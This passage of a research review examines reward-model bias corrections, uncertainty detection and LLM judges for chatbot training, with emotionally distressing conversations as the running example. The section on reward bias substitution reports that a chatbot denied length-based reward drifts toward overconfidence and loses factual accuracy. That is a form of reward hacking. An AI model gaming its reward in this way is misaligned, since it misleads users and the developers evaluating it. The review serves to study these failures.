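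The edit hardly changed benchmark accuracy. One reward model went from 86.7% to 86.8% on RewardBench, and another from 89.0% to 89.1%. When the better reply was the shorter one, the first model improved by only 0.1 points. A plain penalty on length improved it by 7.2 points in those cases but lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points when the better reply was longer. The edit therefore avoids the usual trade-off partly because it has so little effect. When applied to paragraph count, it slightly lowered both models' accuracy in the cases it was meant to help, where the better reply had fewer paragraphs.

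The results were better when the edited reward models labelled data for training chatbots. A Llama chatbot's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with one reward model and from 37.8% to 39.5% with the other. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead gave 40.6%. The gains were less consistent for a Gemma chatbot, with two of the six scores falling slightly.

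The five features may not be faults in the missing category. Counsellors often repeat a client's words to show that they have understood, so removing a preference for shared words could make a reward model worse at judging support. *Beyond Reward Hacking*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), proposes a training penalty that pushes the distribution of scores to be the same for, say, short and long replies. This method has the same difficulty, because the developer must name the feature in advance and be confident that it shouldn't matter.

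A correction may at least have its intended effect on new prompts. Fein and colleagues applied their correction for the penalty on hedging to RewardBench 2 and examined 257 pairs where it changed the reward model's choice. An LLM judge rated how much uncertainty the replies expressed on a ten-point scale, and the new choices averaged 3.3, compared with 2.4 for the old ones. This shows that the correction shifted choices towards hedging, but not that the new choices were better.

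Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, so a chatbot that can no longer earn reward through one may turn to another. They used a Skywork reward model to train a small Llama chatbot with and without a penalty on length. With the strongest penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

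It is less certain that the chatbot earned reward through confidence. Shorter answers may simply have left out useful working, although accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. The experiment also covered only one chatbot and one reward model.

The training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy with a length penalty, although such a penalty could plausibly encourage flattery in personal advice. The researchers examined 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty would tend to favour them.

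Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of several drafts. One correction cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts pooled together. Among drafts for the same prompt, though, all four recent reward models then favoured shorter replies, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias, whichever direction that bias had taken. The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, still improved the chosen replies for four of the five reward models.

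The paper proves that no score on a fixed set of pairs can distinguish a real correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every reply is known. The outcome depends on which replies the chatbot tends to write, and a fixed test set doesn't contain that information. Of 30 published works on correcting biases, none reported enough to distinguish the two. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two chatbots and tracking confidence and sycophancy as well as length. For conversations about distress, it would be worth also tracking warmth and mentions of practical help.

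### Reasoning before scoring

A generative reward model or LLM judge might handle an unfamiliar conversation better if it reasons about the person's situation before giving a verdict. The strongest results come from questions with checkable answers. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 6,800 general pairs. On RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was 36 points more accurate in maths and 34 in code, but only 10 in chat and one in safety. DeepSeek-R1 is also far larger, so reasoning may not account for all of its lead.

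Results in other categories are mixed. On PRMB, step-by-step reasoning made small judges worse at ranking therapy replies, while retrieved material about therapy helped. On creative writing, generative reward models ranged from excellent to barely better than guessing. Reasoning can help a judge catch an arithmetic error, but a judge that hasn't learned what good support looks like may only produce a longer argument for the wrong reply. *Reason Only When Needed* describes a generative reward model that reasons only when it is uncertain. This saves computation, but it depends on the model detecting the conversations it is likely to misjudge.

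### Flagging unfamiliar conversations

A developer could instead withhold the reward model's score when a conversation looks unfamiliar. This requires a reliable measure of unfamiliarity, which can be hard to get from a scalar reward model. If several models trained on the same pairs give very different scores to a reply about grief, the differences may reflect uncertainty about the reply, or only the arbitrary constant that each model adds to all its scores for that prompt.

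Xu and colleagues avoid the problem with a reward model that reads both replies together, predicts which is better, and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead. The next table shows accuracy on RM-Bench when they sent DeepSeek-R1 the pairs farthest from the training data and when they sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

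| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most unfamiliar pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The measure evidently finds pairs that the reward model is likely to get wrong. It was less useful for safety prompts on RewardBench, where sending 42.5% of all pairs raised accuracy from 89.4% to 90.0%, while sending random pairs raised it to 91.6%. The difference may be chance, but safety is the closest of these categories to a crisis, and this approach would work worst if the reward model were wrong there without seeming uncertain.

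*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four other ways of measuring uncertainty, including groups of models whose outputs are combined and a statistical estimate based on the final layer. The best method depended on the data and the base model. Methods that kept the base model fixed did much better when it was already a trained reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They tested on RewardBench, so the ranking could differ for conversations about distress.

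Unfamiliar replies seem easier to detect than unfamiliar prompts, as *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* found in 2023. Such replies can be a useful warning that the reward model is less accurate. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a reward model was right on 75.9% of comparisons when the chatbot's replies resembled those in the training data, but on only 58.1% when they contained wording the data didn't support. A missing category is harder to detect if its replies are written in ordinary chatbot prose, because then only the prompt is unfamiliar.

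*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a reward model that outputs both a score and a label for whether the text belongs to a category it handles well. A developer can then discard the scores for text labeled as outside those categories. But someone must already know which categories the model handles badly, and the usual benchmarks wouldn't show whether grief is one of them.

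Lowering uncertain scores is a less drastic alternative to discarding them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each draft's score before picking the best. This can keep a strange reply to an ordinary question from being picked. But if every draft about a bereavement is equally unfamiliar, the penalty doesn't change their ranking. If some drafts are more familiar than others, the penalty favors the most conventional one, which may be a stock phrase the person didn't want to hear.

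If the reward model withholds a score, training on code and essays will still change how the chatbot answers someone who is grieving, with no reward to correct it. Passing the conversation to an LLM judge helps only if the judge is better than the reward model, and the judges in DistressBench often missed what clinicians considered important. Xu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain pairs could go to human annotators instead. In a missing category, a counsellor could judge those pairs first, and the counsellor's choices could then become training data.
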